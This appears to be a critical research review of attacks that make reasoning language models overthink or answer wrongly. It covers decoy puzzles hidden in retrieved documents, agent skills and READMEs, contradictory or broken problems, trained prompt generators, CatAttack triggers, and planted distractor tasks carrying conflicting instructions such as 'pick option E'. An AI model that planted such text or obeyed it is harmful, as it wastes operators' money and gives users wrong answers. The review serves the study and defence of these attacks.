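Decoys made o1 spend roughly 6,400 to 7,300 extra tokens on every dataset, about as many as it takes to solve the decoy. The most quoted result is the 46-fold increase on SQuAD, where the decoy added 7,280 tokens. On the murder mysteries it added 6,410, but the increase was only 6-fold because o1 already used more tokens on them without a decoy.

If a model normally uses *b* tokens and the decoy adds *a*, the amplification factor is

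(*b* + *a*) / *b* = 1 + *a*/*b*

The average increase for o1 across the five tasks is about 6,650 tokens. With this average as *a* and the normal counts in the table as *b*, the formula gives factors of 13 for FreshQA, 43 for SQuAD, and 6, 10 and 7 for the three MuSR tasks. The measured factors were 13, 46, 6, 10 and 6. Nearly all of the variation therefore comes from differences in how much o1 reasons without a decoy. A SQuAD question usually asks for a fact from a passage of about 120 tokens, and o1 uses only 160 reasoning tokens to answer it.

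The same arithmetic works less well for GPT-5, whose extra tokens ranged from 2,790 on SQuAD to 5,040 on team allocation. It used more tokens on the same kind of decoy when the surrounding task was harder. Its highest factor was still on SQuAD, where the increase was smallest.

An operator who pays per token should therefore look first at the added tokens. The factor is more useful for judging how much a response stands out from ordinary traffic, but it doesn't measure how visible the decoy is. The decoy added about 330 tokens to o1's input, which is less than 5% of a typical FreshQA input but twice the length of the entire SQuAD input. So o1's largest factor comes from the setting where the planted text would be easiest to notice.

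Two of the baselines for o4-mini in the nine-model table also appear to be swapped. The table gives 100 reasoning tokens without the decoy on FreshQA and 390 on SQuAD, with factors of 9 and 36 respectively. Each factor roughly fits the other dataset's baseline but not its own.

### Other models and other effort settings

An attacker may not be able to test decoys on the model behind a particular assistant. Kumar and colleagues tuned decoys on one model, tried them on others, and measured the following amplification factors.

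| Model used to tune the decoy | Factor on o1 | Factor on o1-mini | Factor on DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 18.1 | 6.2 | 12.0 |
| o1-mini | 2.9 | 16.8 | 7.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 11.4 | 4.4 | 10.5 |

Every decoy worked to some extent on every model, though decoys tuned on o1-mini lost most of their effect on o1. A decoy tuned on o1 did slightly better on DeepSeek-R1 than one tuned on DeepSeek-R1, but a gap that small may be noise. Transfer from DeepSeek-R1 to o1 is especially useful to an attacker, because DeepSeek-R1 is an open model that anyone with the hardware can run privately.

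Developers can set o1's reasoning effort to low, medium or high. At low effort, the decoy raised the average from 345 tokens to 4,940, a factor of 14.3. At high effort, it raised the average from 806 to 10,176, a factor of 12.6. Although the relative increase was slightly larger at low effort, the decoy added fewer tokens, about 4,600 compared with 6,600 at medium and 9,400 at high. Lowering the effort from high to low therefore roughly halved the extra work but did not stop the attack.

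Kumar and colleagues report that newer models are more vulnerable. On FreshQA with a decoy, OpenAI's o3-mini used 2,180 reasoning tokens and the later GPT-5 used 3,610. Claude 3.7 used 1,710, while Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, used about 3,900. Newer models still try to solve decoy problems, but the trend depends on which models are compared. The older o1 used more tokens than GPT-5 under attack on all five tasks, including about twice as many on FreshQA. GPT-5 also used fewer tokens than o3-mini on SQuAD, 2,940 against 4,900.

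### Images, coding agents and a trial in ChatGPT

In the image version of the attack, Kumar and colleagues added labels, comparisons, artistic effects or other visual details to ordinary pictures instead of inserting a puzzle. They then asked GPT-5 simple questions about what the pictures showed, using 15 plain pictures and 15 altered ones. When they asked what one should know about an apple, GPT-5 used 576 reasoning tokens with the plain photograph and up to 1,664 with an altered one. For a cat, the count rose from 704 to 1,408.

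These increases are much smaller than those from text, and some of the extra reasoning may have been useful, since a poster full of facts about apples is relevant to someone who asks what to know about apples. GPT-5 used facts from the pictures in its answers, and in one case it pointed out errors in the image. The visible answer therefore changed, whereas the text attack was meant to leave it unchanged.

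For coding agents, the researchers hid decoys in skills, project README files and the code itself. They ran OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude agents on 90 clean and 90 poisoned samples, 30 for each hiding place. The tasks were small programs and web applications, and the decoy's solution determined a minor detail of the program, such as a shape or a colour scheme. This gave the agent a reason to solve the decoy and still left the user with working software.

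In one example, an agent used 215 tokens to create a blackjack game with a clean skill and 9,693 with a poisoned one, about 45 times as many. Average increases were lower, with the paper's summary giving up to 17-fold for coding agents and its conclusion giving 12.7-fold. Sometimes the agent wrote a short program to solve the MDP instead of working through it in its reasoning. An agent that can run code may therefore avoid much of the extra reasoning when the decoy problem is mainly arithmetic.

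The trial in ChatGPT came closest to ordinary use. The researchers uploaded a document about Mars landings and asked who was the first person to land there. ChatGPT took 11 seconds with the clean document and 93 seconds with the decoy added. It answered correctly both times that no human has landed on Mars, but the second reply ended "in a fun twist, true". A single demonstration is weak evidence of typical delays, but it shows that the attack could work in a finished consumer product and that it was not fully hidden from the user.

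### Whether strong models ignore decoys

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ExtendAttack*, argue that a fixed, irrelevant decoy fails because strong models recognise it and move on, while weaker ones lose track of the task and give wrong answers. They had an interest in finding weaknesses in OverThink because it competes with their own attack, which disguises letters of the prompt as numbers that the model has to decode. They tested a generic OverThink decoy on 60 competition maths problems and two sets of programming tasks. The table gives the programming results before and after they added the decoy. The token counts cover the whole output, including the answer.

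| Model | HumanEval: tokens | HumanEval: accuracy | BigCodeBench: tokens | BigCodeBench: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 769 → 951 | 97.6% → 97.0% | 1,590 → 1,971 | 62.7% → 62.7% |
| o3-mini | 839 → 9,200 | 97.0% → 95.7% | 1,496 → 9,467 | 71.3% → 59.3% |
| QwQ-32B | 2,823 → 8,988 | 97.0% → 73.8% | 4,535 → 12,818 | 63.3% → 15.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 3,413 → 7,540 | 97.6% → 65.9% | 5,290 → 10,338 | 64.7% → 22.0% |

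The results for o3 support the first half of the objection. The decoy added fewer than 400 tokens on either programming set. On the maths problems, o3's output grew by 8% for the 2024 competition and shrank by 7% for the 2025 one. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, the model writes that the exercise seems unrelated to the function it has to code and that it will ignore the exercise.

The two open models, QwQ-32B and Qwen3-32B, support the second half. But o3-mini fits neither half on HumanEval, where its output grew elevenfold and its accuracy fell by just over one point. This result is close to the effect claimed for OverThink, and the output was three times what the rival attack produced from the same model.

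OverThink's results make the objection look too broad. Kumar and colleagues did not test o3, but there is no simple link between strength and resistance among the nine models they did test. GPT-5 is newer than o3, and it still used thousands of extra tokens on the decoy in every task. DeepSeek-R1, one of the older models, came closest to ignoring the decoy, but only on the MuSR stories. The accuracy losses they report in this test are all much smaller than the 48 points that QwQ-32B lost on BigCodeBench.

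Where the two groups placed the decoy may explain much of this. Kumar and colleagues put it in an article or story that the model had reason to consult. In the example from Zhu and colleagues, the decoy is the "retrieved context" for a programming task that needs no outside information, which makes it easier to dismiss. The type of task may also account for some of the lost accuracy, since an extra word can stop a program from running but leaves a sentence about Mars correct. Zhu and colleagues attribute the losses to disrupted reasoning and did not test this alternative.

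## Contradictions and crafted prompts that delay stopping

Some attacks lengthen reasoning by giving the model a question with no satisfactory answer. The model may keep working on it until it gives up or reaches the token cap. A decoy problem, by contrast, has a solution, and the model can return to the user's question after finding it.

### Questions with a missing premise

The simplest question that delays stopping leaves out a fact the answer depends on. In *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (2025), Fan, Li and colleagues asked DeepSeek-R1 for the value of *a* without giving any information about *a*. The model generated thousands of tokens over several minutes before answering 2.

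They define a problem as having a missing premise if it has exactly one valid answer with that premise but not without it. They made such problems in several ways, such as removing one number from each of 582 school maths problems in the GSM8K dataset and one premise from each of 58 competition problems in the harder MATH dataset. The table gives average response lengths for GSM8K. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 are not reasoning models.

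| Model | Tokens, original problem | Tokens, number missing | Factor | Pointed out the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 348 | 838 | 2.4 | 55.7% |
| o3-mini | 384 | 1,516 | 3.9 | 23.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,226 | 3,246 | 2.6 | 16.5% |
| GPT-4o | 212 | 202 | 1.0 | 46.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 156 | 103 | 0.7 | 54.5% |

o1 pointed out the gap more often than any other model Fan and colleagues tested on this set, although it used four times as many tokens as GPT-4o. Their conclusion that reasoning models lack critical thinking is therefore too sweeping. Token use also grew less on some harder problems, such as those in MATH, where o1-mini went from 1,913 tokens to 2,193.

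The models' responses usually expressed doubt early on about whether the problem was solvable. GPT-4o, used to label the reasoning steps, marked such doubt in 95.5% of DeepSeek-R1's responses to the incomplete GSM8K problems, on average at about the second step. Yet only 16.5% of DeepSeek-R1's answers pointed out that information was missing. Between the first doubt and the answer, the reasoning models typically went back over the question, proposed an interpretation of what the user had meant and then questioned it. DeepSeek-R1 used the word "but" an average of 49 times per response, compared with 7 on the original problems.

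Fan and colleagues suspect that training rewards correct answers without limiting length enough. They also trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on 50 of DeepSeek-R1's responses to unsolvable formulas. The small model then wrote longer responses to both complete and incomplete problems, and pointed out missing information less often. The habit evidently passes easily from one model to another. The test is weaker evidence of where the habit comes from, because 50 long responses to solvable problems might have had a similar effect.

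### Why a contradiction keeps checking going

A missing premise leaves too many possible answers, while a contradiction leaves none. Suppose that a pencil and a pen together cost 5 euros, that two pencils and two pens together cost 12 euros, and that someone asks for the price of a pencil. If *p* is the price of a pencil and *q* the price of a pen, then

*p* + *q* = 5 and 2*p* + 2*q* = 12

If the pencil costs 2 euros and the pen costs 3, the first condition holds because one of each costs 5 euros, but two of each cost 10 euros, not the required 12. Raising the pen to 4 euros meets the second condition but breaks the first, because one of each now costs 6. Any pair of prices that meets one condition fails the other, so a model that proposes prices and checks them always finds a reason to go back.

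The model can quickly prove that no prices fit by doubling the first condition, which gives 10 euros for two of each instead of 12. But it then has to accept "there is no answer" as its answer. If it assumes that the question must have one, it can look for another reading, such as that the 12 is a misprint or that the two pens are of different kinds. Each reading creates a new problem that the model can solve and check, but nothing in the question confirms that the reading is right. Unlike the cells in a Sudoku, the possible readings have no clear limit.

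A current model would probably deal with the pencil example in a few lines, so an attacker needs a contradiction that the model is less likely to recognise or accept.

### Evolving broken maths problems

In *Inducing Overthink*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) automated the search for such problems with a genetic algorithm, which keeps the best candidates from each round and recombines them. A language model first splits ordinary maths problems into premises and final questions. The algorithm then swaps questions or premises between problems, deletes premises, or inserts premises from other problems. In one example, a problem about roses in a vase gained a sentence about pastries and ended by asking about pencils and crayons. The researchers call the starting problem coherent, but it was already inconsistent, because someone throws away four roses from a vase that held two.

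Each candidate's score combines the length of the target model's reasoning with a count of words such as "but" and "wait". Counting these words is meant to favour problems that make a model reconsider over problems that only make it wordy. The best combinations produced longer outputs than scoring by length alone, though some combinations did worse.

Wang and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-Thinking, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. On MATH, DeepSeek-R1's average output rose from 355 tokens on the original problems to 8,817 on the evolved ones, a factor of 25. The other three models' averages rose by factors of 3.6 to 4.2. The headline result, a 26.1-fold increase, compares DeepSeek-R1's longest output on each set of problems, 467 tokens and 12,206 tokens.

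DeepSeek-R1's baseline is suspiciously low for competition problems. In another test in the same paper, the model averaged 1,259 tokens on original MATH problems, and Fan and colleagues measured 3,200 on theirs. With a baseline of 1,259, the average increase would be sevenfold. Wang and colleagues also repeated the search ten times from different starting problems, but they don't name the model they used. Average output grew about 8-fold on MATH and 11-fold on two sets of school problems. It was also two to three times as long as on the hand-made problems with missing premises, which is better evidence that the search helps.

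An attacker can run the search on a model other than the target. Problems evolved on Qwen3-14B, a small open model, raised o3's average token count on MATH from 1,303 to 3,406. For some combinations of model and task, token counts increased little even when the search ran on the target itself. On the easiest school problems, for example, Gemini 2.5 Flash went from 455 tokens to 594.

### Contradictions in retrieved documents

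*CODE* leaves the user's question intact and puts the contradiction in a retrieved document. The attack targets questions with numeric answers. For each question, a language model writes a passage with three statements, each giving a different number and a plausible reason for the difference, such as a narrower or wider definition of what to count. The passage also states that exactly two of the statements are true, although its evidence supports only one, so no number the model picks can explain that claim. The attack then rewords the passage repeatedly and keeps the versions that make the target model reason longest.

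The researchers used 200 questions each from HotpotQA and MuSiQue and planted one passage per question. The table gives the results for HotpotQA.

| Model | Reasoning tokens without passage | With passage | Factor | Accuracy without and with passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 383 | 7,996 | 21 | 50%, 75% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1,549 | 10,721 | 7 | 57%, 72% |
| Qwen-Plus | 2,252 | 55,665 | 25 | 54%, 78% |
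| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 941 | 9,795 | 10 | 50%, 62% |
| GPT-5.1 | 447 | 3,376 | 8 | 72%, 81% |

On MuSiQue, the factors ranged from 5 to 22. The paper also reports factors of up to 43. These are averages of the factors for individual questions, so they give great weight to questions that normally need few tokens.

The attack slowed the models down but raised their accuracy, because one of the three statements contains the correct answer. The results therefore don't show whether answers would stay correct if the attacker didn't know the right number. The attacker also has to anticipate the question. The retrieval system found the planted passage every time, but each passage had been written for the question that retrieved it.

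The original contradictory passage caused more of the extra reasoning than the rewording did. For DeepSeek-V3.2, adding a fourth statement raised the average from 7,446 to 8,460 tokens and lowered accuracy from 89% to 82%. The researchers did not test a similar passage without contradictions, so some of the effect may come from having more relevant evidence to read. Their prompt also told the model to act as a fact-checker and check the question against its own knowledge, which may have led it to reason longer about the conflict.

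### Training a model to write the prompts

In ReasoningBomb, Liu and colleagues trained a language model to write the attack prompts. They required the prompts to be short and to sound natural, since filters easily catch gibberish. They also required that the search for better prompts not slow down as it finds them.

Liu and colleagues measure the first requirement by dividing the number of output tokens by the number of prompt tokens. This ratio differs from the amplification factor, which compares usage with and without an attack. If a provider caps output at *C* tokens, a prompt of *L* tokens that reaches the cap has a ratio of *C*/*L*. Among prompts that reach the cap, shorter ones therefore score higher, and Liu and colleagues conclude that the best attack is the shortest prompt that reliably produces near-maximal output.

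However, the ratio of output to input tokens is a poor guide to the damage. The researchers estimate that the provider's cost is roughly proportional to all the tokens it processes, and a short prompt adds very few. With a limit of 128 tokens per prompt, their prompts averaged 60 tokens and produced 17,096, a ratio of 287. With a limit of 256, the prompts averaged 181 tokens and produced 18,759, a ratio of 104. The longer prompts cost the provider more, although their ratio is about a third as high.

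The third requirement addresses a problem specific to slowdown attacks. If a search judges candidate prompts by how long the victim model reasons, each test takes longer as the candidates improve. When Liu and colleagues timed DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B on seven increasingly effective prompts, the time per prompt rose from 23 seconds to 191, and the whole series took ten minutes.

They avoided this by predicting the length instead of measuring it. They recorded how long an open model reasoned on a varied set of prompts, then trained a small neural network to predict that length from the model's internal state just after it had read a prompt. After that, the open model only had to read each candidate prompt, not answer it, so the time spent on each one no longer depended on the length of the answer.

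Liu and colleagues report that each prediction takes 0.2 milliseconds. A model with 32 billion parameters can't read a prompt that quickly, so the figure probably covers only the small network. Even so, reading a short prompt takes far less time than answering it.

The network's predictions are rough, but they can be enough for the search, which only has to rank candidates against one another. On prompts held back from training, the correlation between predicted and true length was 0.56. Given two prompts, the network picked the one with the longer reasoning 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It did about equally well at predicting the reasoning length of Qwen3-32B, a model it had not been trained on. These figures exclude responses that reached the length limit, which are the ones an attacker wants most.

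Across eight reasoning models, the prompts with the 256-token limit produced an average of 19,263 reasoning tokens. The next table gives total output, including the answer, for four of these models. The table's average also covers four other reasoning models and two models without separate reasoning.

| Prompts | Average of ten models | DeepSeek-R1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
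| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 1,158 | 791 | 401 | 1,232 | 781 |
| Trick questions (SimpleBench) | 4,267 | 6,407 | 4,253 | 1,505 | 2,411 |
| Competition maths (AIME 2024) | 11,926 | 18,136 | 9,591 | 2,222 | 11,534 |
| Puzzles by an ordinary language model | 13,904 | 15,721 | 20,465 | 6,400 | 15,949 |
| ReasoningBomb | 18,759 | 21,538 | 24,701 | 6,783 | 21,646 |

The paper's summary reports an increase of 6 to 7 times the tokens of benign queries, which matches the mean of the first two rows. The increase is 16-fold over factual questions alone, but only 1.6-fold over competition maths. Puzzles that a language model wrote without special training came within 6% of ReasoningBomb on GPT-5. In the same test, OverThink's decoys produced more tokens than ReasoningBomb on GPT-5 (11,301) and MiniMax-M2 (31,498 against 30,924), but only 1,067 on DeepSeek-R1.

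### Encoded letters, optimised suffixes and personas

Zhu and colleagues' ExtendAttack encodes letters of the request as numbers, which gives the model extra decoding work but leaves the request answerable. On the programming tasks in HumanEval, o3's output grew from 769 tokens to 2,153 while its accuracy stayed at 97.6%. On the 2024 competition maths problems, where o3 already reasoned at length, output grew only from 8,571 tokens to 11,798.

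The model eventually finishes decoding, and in tests on QwQ-32B and Qwen3-32B, encoding more than half of the eligible characters made the output only slightly longer. The prompt also needs a note that explains the code. Without the note, QwQ-32B's output on BigCodeBench fell from 8,891 tokens to 5,122. Zhu and colleagues think the model guessed the words from the remaining letters.

The Excessive Reasoning Attack adds a suffix to the prompt. An optimiser tunes the suffix to prolong the reasoning and delay the end of the response, among other goals. It uses gradients, which measure how small changes to the input would change the model's output. Gradients require access to a model's internals, so an attacker who targets a closed model has to tune the suffix on an open one and hope it also works on the target. Liu and colleagues object that the tuned text is gibberish. They did not test this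 attack but did test Engorgio, an earlier one that also relies on gradients. Its prompts produced fewer than 750 output tokens on average, fewer than short factual questions did. An attacker who can tamper with training data can instead train the model to reason at length when a prompt contains a particular phrase, as Liu, Li and colleagues showed in *BadThink*.

*From Role Prompt to Infinite Thinking* (Mou, Ni and colleagues, 2026) puts a persona in front of the request and leaves the request itself unchanged. A language model generates a persona to suit the task, such as a novice who keeps rechecking the work and puts off a conclusion. The target model then solves the task in that role.

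Mou and colleagues tested this attack on 210 maths, programming and general prompts and compared it with earlier attacks. The table gives the average number of reasoning tokens for the four reasoning models.

| Model | No attack | Genetic algorithm | OverThink | ExtendAttack | Persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 3,643 | 3,746 | 3,876 | 8,122 | 5,422 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2,996 | 4,078 | 6,166 | 9,015 | 7,093 |
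| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1,253 | 4,004 | 3,662 | 6,363 | 8,788 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 4,139 | 6,151 | 13,992 | 19,082 | 11,979 |

ExtendAttack produced the most reasoning on three of the four models. The persona attack scores higher in the paper mainly because Mou and colleagues also count the visible answer. On Qwen3.5-Plus, the persona increased reasoning by about half, but the answer grew from 374 tokens to 16,848, which a user would notice. The highest average increase, a factor of 7.64 on Gemini 3.5 Flash, also includes the answer. The paper's larger figure, 207.64, comes from a single prompt on a DeepSeek model, whose output grew from 106 tokens to 22,010. The researchers measured length and how natural the text was, but not whether the answers stayed correct.

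The genetic algorithm did much worse here than in its original tests, increasing total output by factors of 1.75 to 4.69 on the four models. The two tests may not be comparable, because the algorithm's prompts averaged between 1,000 and 2,800 tokens in this comparison, while Wang and colleagues reported inputs of 90 to 165 tokens.

### When the attacker is the user

Few of these attacks are strictly padding, meaning plausible but irrelevant text added to the context. The persona qualifies because it leaves the original request intact below it. The passages in *CODE* enter the context as padding does, but they work because they are relevant to the question. An optimised suffix is also added text, but it is hardly plausible. The genetic algorithm and ExtendAttack rewrite the request, and ReasoningBomb replaces it. With these three attacks, deleting irrelevant text is not enough to restore a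 harmless prompt.

The difference largely follows from who the attacker is. Someone who plants a document can't choose the user's question and usually needs the answer to stay correct, while an attacker who is also the user controls the whole prompt and can ignore the answer. The genetic algorithm's broken problems often have no correct answer, so they wouldn't work for a hidden slowdown attack, but a hostile subscriber can still use them. Telling the model to distrust retrieved text doesn't stop this attacker, because the problem arrives as an ordinary user request. The main limit on such a user is price, since the attack makes financial sense only where someone else pays for the tokens.

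The fair comparison also depends on who the attacker is. A web page that turns a 500-token question into a 10,000-token one has caused nearly all of the extra work. A hostile user could have sent a hard but legitimate problem instead, so a crafted prompt should be compared with such problems. By that standard, ReasoningBomb's advantage is 57% over competition maths, or 35% over puzzles that any language model can write.

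## Irrelevant text that makes the answer wrong

Some attackers want the model to give a wrong answer, such as an undeserved high mark from a model that grades written work. Two 2025 studies provide most of the evidence that irrelevant text can make reasoning models answer wrongly. The first added a single sentence to maths problems. The second inserted an unrelated task and an instruction that conflicted with the real one. The headline figures of both studies probably overstate the effect of the irrelevant text alone.

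### How CatAttack finds its triggers

CatAttack is an automated search for triggers, pieces of irrelevant text that can be added after any maths problem to make a model answer it wrongly. In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) wanted triggers that would mislead DeepSeek-R1. R1 reasons at length before each answer, which makes thousands of trials slow and expensive, so they searched on DeepSeek-V3, a cheaper non-reasoning model from the same family.

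In each round, GPT-4o adds text before or after a problem without changing the problem's wording. It then critiques and revises the addition, because the additions often introduced misleading numbers that changed the problem's meaning. V3 answers the altered problem, and another model compares its answer with the correct one. If V3 answered correctly, GPT-4o receives the failed attempt and tries a different addition, for up to 20 rounds.

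The researchers started with 2,000 problems and dropped 382 that V3 got wrong without any added text. Of the remaining 1,618, the search made V3 fail on 574, or 35%. They gave those 574 altered problems to R1, which got 114 wrong. When they checked the 114 by hand, about 60% still meant the same as the original, and in about 80% of those, R1's answer differed from the one the researchers worked out themselves. That leaves roughly 55 real failures, about one in ten of the problems R1 received. The researchers don't report how R1 did on the unaltered versions, so it might have gotten some of these wrong without the added text.

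Many of the additions fitted only one problem. The researchers picked three that could follow any problem:

- general advice, in this case to save part of one's earnings
- trivia, in this case about how much cats sleep
- a misleading numerical hint, which asks whether the answer might be around 175

The hint proposes an answer, so it is not irrelevant in the way the cat fact is. In one geometry problem, R1 correctly answered 61 after 2,346 tokens. With the hint, it used 16,420 tokens, calculated 94, found that this led to contradictions, and settled on 175 because the problem seemed to suggest it. The savings advice proposes no answer, yet in another example R1's response grew from 5,602 tokens to 11,291 and the model dropped a condition that it had applied correctly before. The researchers selected both examples, which therefore show that such errors can happen but not how often.

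### From 1.5% to 4.5%

To measure how often this happens, Rajeev and colleagues added the three triggers to 225 other problems from nine sources. They ran R1 and a smaller model trained on R1's outputs six times on each version. The table gives error rates as multiples of the rate on the unaltered problems.

| Added text | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Savings advice | 1.7 | 1.94 |
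| Cat trivia | 1.0 | 1.24 |
| Numerical hint | 2.0 | 1.24 |
| Any of the three | 3.0 | 2.83 |

The paper's summary reports a combined increase of more than 300%. R1's error rate tripled from 1.5% to 4.5%, which is an increase of 200%. On 225 problems, that means about ten errors instead of about three. The distilled model's error rate rose from about 2.8% to 8%.

The summary also claims that the cat sentence more than doubles the chance of a wrong answer, but in the table it has no effect on R1 and raises the smaller model's errors by about a quarter. An article in The Decoder, *Cat attack on reasoning model shows how important context engineering is*, reported that phrases like the one about cats triple error rates, but no single sentence did that to either model.

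The combined figure has a more basic problem. It counts a problem as failed if any of the three triggers led to a wrong answer, so each problem had three chances to fail. The 1.5% baseline comes from ten runs per problem and appears to be an average, which gives the chance of failure in a single run. Three harmless sentences would also have pushed the combined figure above the baseline. If every run had an independent 1.5% chance of going wrong, the chance of at least one error in three runs would be

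1 − (1 − 0.015)³ ≈ 4.4%

which is almost the whole effect. For the distilled model, the same calculation gives 8.3%, slightly more than the 8% observed.

A model that fails on a hard problem once is likely to fail on it again, so runs on the same problem are not independent. If errors under the three triggers had been independent, R1's separate error rates of about 2.6%, 1.5% and 3% would have combined to 6.9%, but the actual combined rate was 4.5%. Three runs on the unaltered problems would therefore probably have produced a combined error rate between 1.5% and 4.4%. The researchers had enough runs to calculate this rate but don't report it.

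The rows for single triggers don't have this flaw, since each problem has only one chance per run to be answered wrongly. In those rows, the numerical hint appears to have doubled R1's errors, and the savings advice appears to have raised them by 70%. But R1 made so few errors that a handful of problems it answers inconsistently could account for much of the difference. Rajeev and colleagues call the hint the most effective trigger across all models, but the savings advice raised errors more on the distilled model.

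### Longer responses and later tests

The triggers affected response length more often than correctness. The next table gives the share of responses that were more than 1.5, 2 and 4 times as long as the response to the unaltered problem.

| Model | Over 1.5 times | Over 2 times | Over 4 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 16.8% | 6.0% | 3.0% |
| o1 | 26.4% | 9.9% | 1.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 28.0% | 16.2% | 4.8% |
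| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 42.2% | 32.5% | 15.3% |

Rajeev and colleagues also don't give a baseline for these figures, the share of second runs that would pass each limit by chance. Reasoning length varies from run to run, so even without a trigger, about half of all second runs would be longer than the first, and some would be much longer.

*Excessive Reasoning Attack on Reasoning LLMs* (2025) compared CatAttack with a new optimised suffix attack and found that CatAttack doesn't reliably trigger long reasoning. The paper was promoting the rival attack, but its result is what one would expect if much of the slowdown in the table is ordinary variation.

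Independent tests of the error rates are harder to find. Rajeev and colleagues presented a later version of their own work at a 2025 conference, using 1,000 school maths problems from GSM8K. Some models became up to 700% more likely to answer incorrectly, according to *Cats confuse reasoning LLM's?*, a summary by Weights & Biases, which makes machine-learning tools. The summary gives no absolute rates, and a sevenfold or eightfold increase can still mean few extra errors if a model rarely fails on school maths.

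There is better evidence that a different kind of irrelevant text lowers accuracy. In *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) tested 38 models on 60 graduate economics problems with and without an irrelevant passage, giving them the same number of attempts at each version. With the passage added, accuracy fell by 12.3 percentage points, and reasoning models lost as much as the others. The passages were about economics and typically 37 words long, so they resembled the problem far more than a fact about cats does. In other tests of harmless distractors, reasoning models lost 14 to 20 points on maths problems in *DAGGER* (2026), but Gemini 2.5 Pro's causal judgements hardly changed in *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (2026).

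### A planted task with a conflicting instruction

The second study, *Distractor Injection Attacks on Large Reasoning Models*, reports far larger losses. A team at Amazon put the real task in the system prompt, where an operator's instructions normally go. In the user's prompt, they planted a block of text containing an unrelated problem for the model to solve first and an instruction about the final answer.

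The instruction always conflicted with the real task. On multiple-choice questions, it told the model to always pick option E. These questions normally have four options, so a model that obeyed was always wrong. When the task was to score two responses, the instruction specified both scores in advance. A label also identified the block as a hidden instruction, which makes it much easier to spot than most adversarial padding.

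The team used five types of distractor task:

- simple arithmetic with random numbers
- completing a sequence of brackets
- logic-grid puzzles
- competition programming
- problems from AIME 2025, a US maths competition

The evaluation covered six models and five benchmarks. The table shows accuracy for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. "Instruction only" means the block contained the conflicting instruction but no problem to solve. The "with a task" columns show the range across the five types.

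| Benchmark | Claude: no attack | Claude: instruction only | Claude: with a task | R1: no attack | R1: instruction only | R1: with a task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Redux (general knowledge) | 99.0% | 88.9% | 84.9–89.9% | 89.2% | under 1% | under 1% |
| MATH-500 (maths) | 98.0% | 80.3% | 69.2–95.7% | 96.1% | under 1% | up to 3.5% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 93.1% | 86.7% | 85.2–91.4% | 88.0% | 47.7% | 8.1–44.5% |
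| BFCL V3 (tool use) | 55.3% | 53.4% | 52.5–53.7% | 49.8% | 46.2% | 9.2–44.2% |
| JudgeLM (scoring responses) | 85.0% | 84.5% | 79.9–83.4% | 70.5% | 2.6% | up to 1.2% |

R1's accuracy collapsed on three of the five benchmarks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did much better, but logic puzzles still lowered its MATH-500 accuracy by 29 points, which doesn't fit the team's description of its losses as limited. Claude also sometimes worked on the planted problems and still got its own task right. With AIME problems planted beside the MATH-500 questions, a reviewing model classed 40.5% of Claude's answers as distracted, but Claude's accuracy fell by only 2.3 points.

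The team sees a gap between open and closed models in these results, but Claude was the only closed model they tested, and the open models did not all fail to the same degree. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small model trained on R1's outputs, scored 72.1% on MATH-500 with arithmetic planted in the prompt, while R1 scored 2.2%. The smaller model is weaker at maths, so it must have scored higher by ignoring the planted instruction more often. A model that is good at finding and carrying out instructions may do worse here unless it has also learned whose instructions to follow.

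The drop in accuracy also depended on where the block appeared in the prompt. Across models and tasks, it averaged 60.4% when the block was at the end, 52.5% in the middle and 48.7% at the start. According to the paper's summary, distractors reduce accuracy "by up to 60%", but that is about the average for the end position, and R1's losses on MMLU-Redux were close to 90 points.

### What the planted task adds

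The team attributes the lost accuracy to the planted reasoning, which they say hijacks the model's own reasoning. The instruction-only results help test this explanation. For these, the team wrote four plain injections, including one with an order to ignore earlier instructions and one with a false claim that the real task was already complete. All four used the same conflicting instruction and positions as the main attack, and the table above shows their average result.

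The instruction alone brought R1's score on MMLU-Redux below 1%, so adding a puzzle could hardly lower it further. A model too confused to answer would guess and get about a quarter of four-option questions right, so a score under 1% means R1 almost always chose the answer the instruction demanded, which was never correct. The results on MATH-500 and JudgeLM follow the same pattern. Someone who wants a better score from an R1 judge therefore doesn't need a puzzle, which would only add a delay that might give the attack away.

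The planted task did have a large effect on the number of tokens, as the next table shows for R1.

| Planted text | MMLU-Redux: accuracy | MMLU-Redux: tokens | BFCL V3: accuracy | BFCL V3: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.2% | 941 | 49.8% | 347 |
| Instruction only | under 1% | 542 | 46.2% | 533 |
| Brackets | under 1% | 1,381 | 44.2% | 1,195 |
| Arithmetic | under 1% | 1,649 | 38.4% | 1,086 |
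| Logic puzzle | under 1% | 3,373 | 19.6% | 1,719 |
| AIME problem | under 1% | 4,928 | 22.3% | 3,343 |
| Programming | under 1% | 4,739 | 9.2% | 3,994 |

With the instruction alone, R1 used fewer tokens on MMLU-Redux than it did without an attack, since picking option E takes little thought. Adding an AIME problem to the instruction increased token use ninefold but did not change accuracy.

In tool use, by contrast, the instruction lowered R1's score by less than 4 points, while a programming problem lowered it by 41. Qwen3-8B's score fell from 55.6% to 55.4% with the instruction and to 36.3% with a programming problem. These results are the best support for the team's account, but they also weaken its claim that the difficulty of the planted task matters little, because the tasks that took the most tokens generally lowered tool-use scores the most. On IFEval, most of the planted tasks also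 lowered R1's score more than the instruction did.

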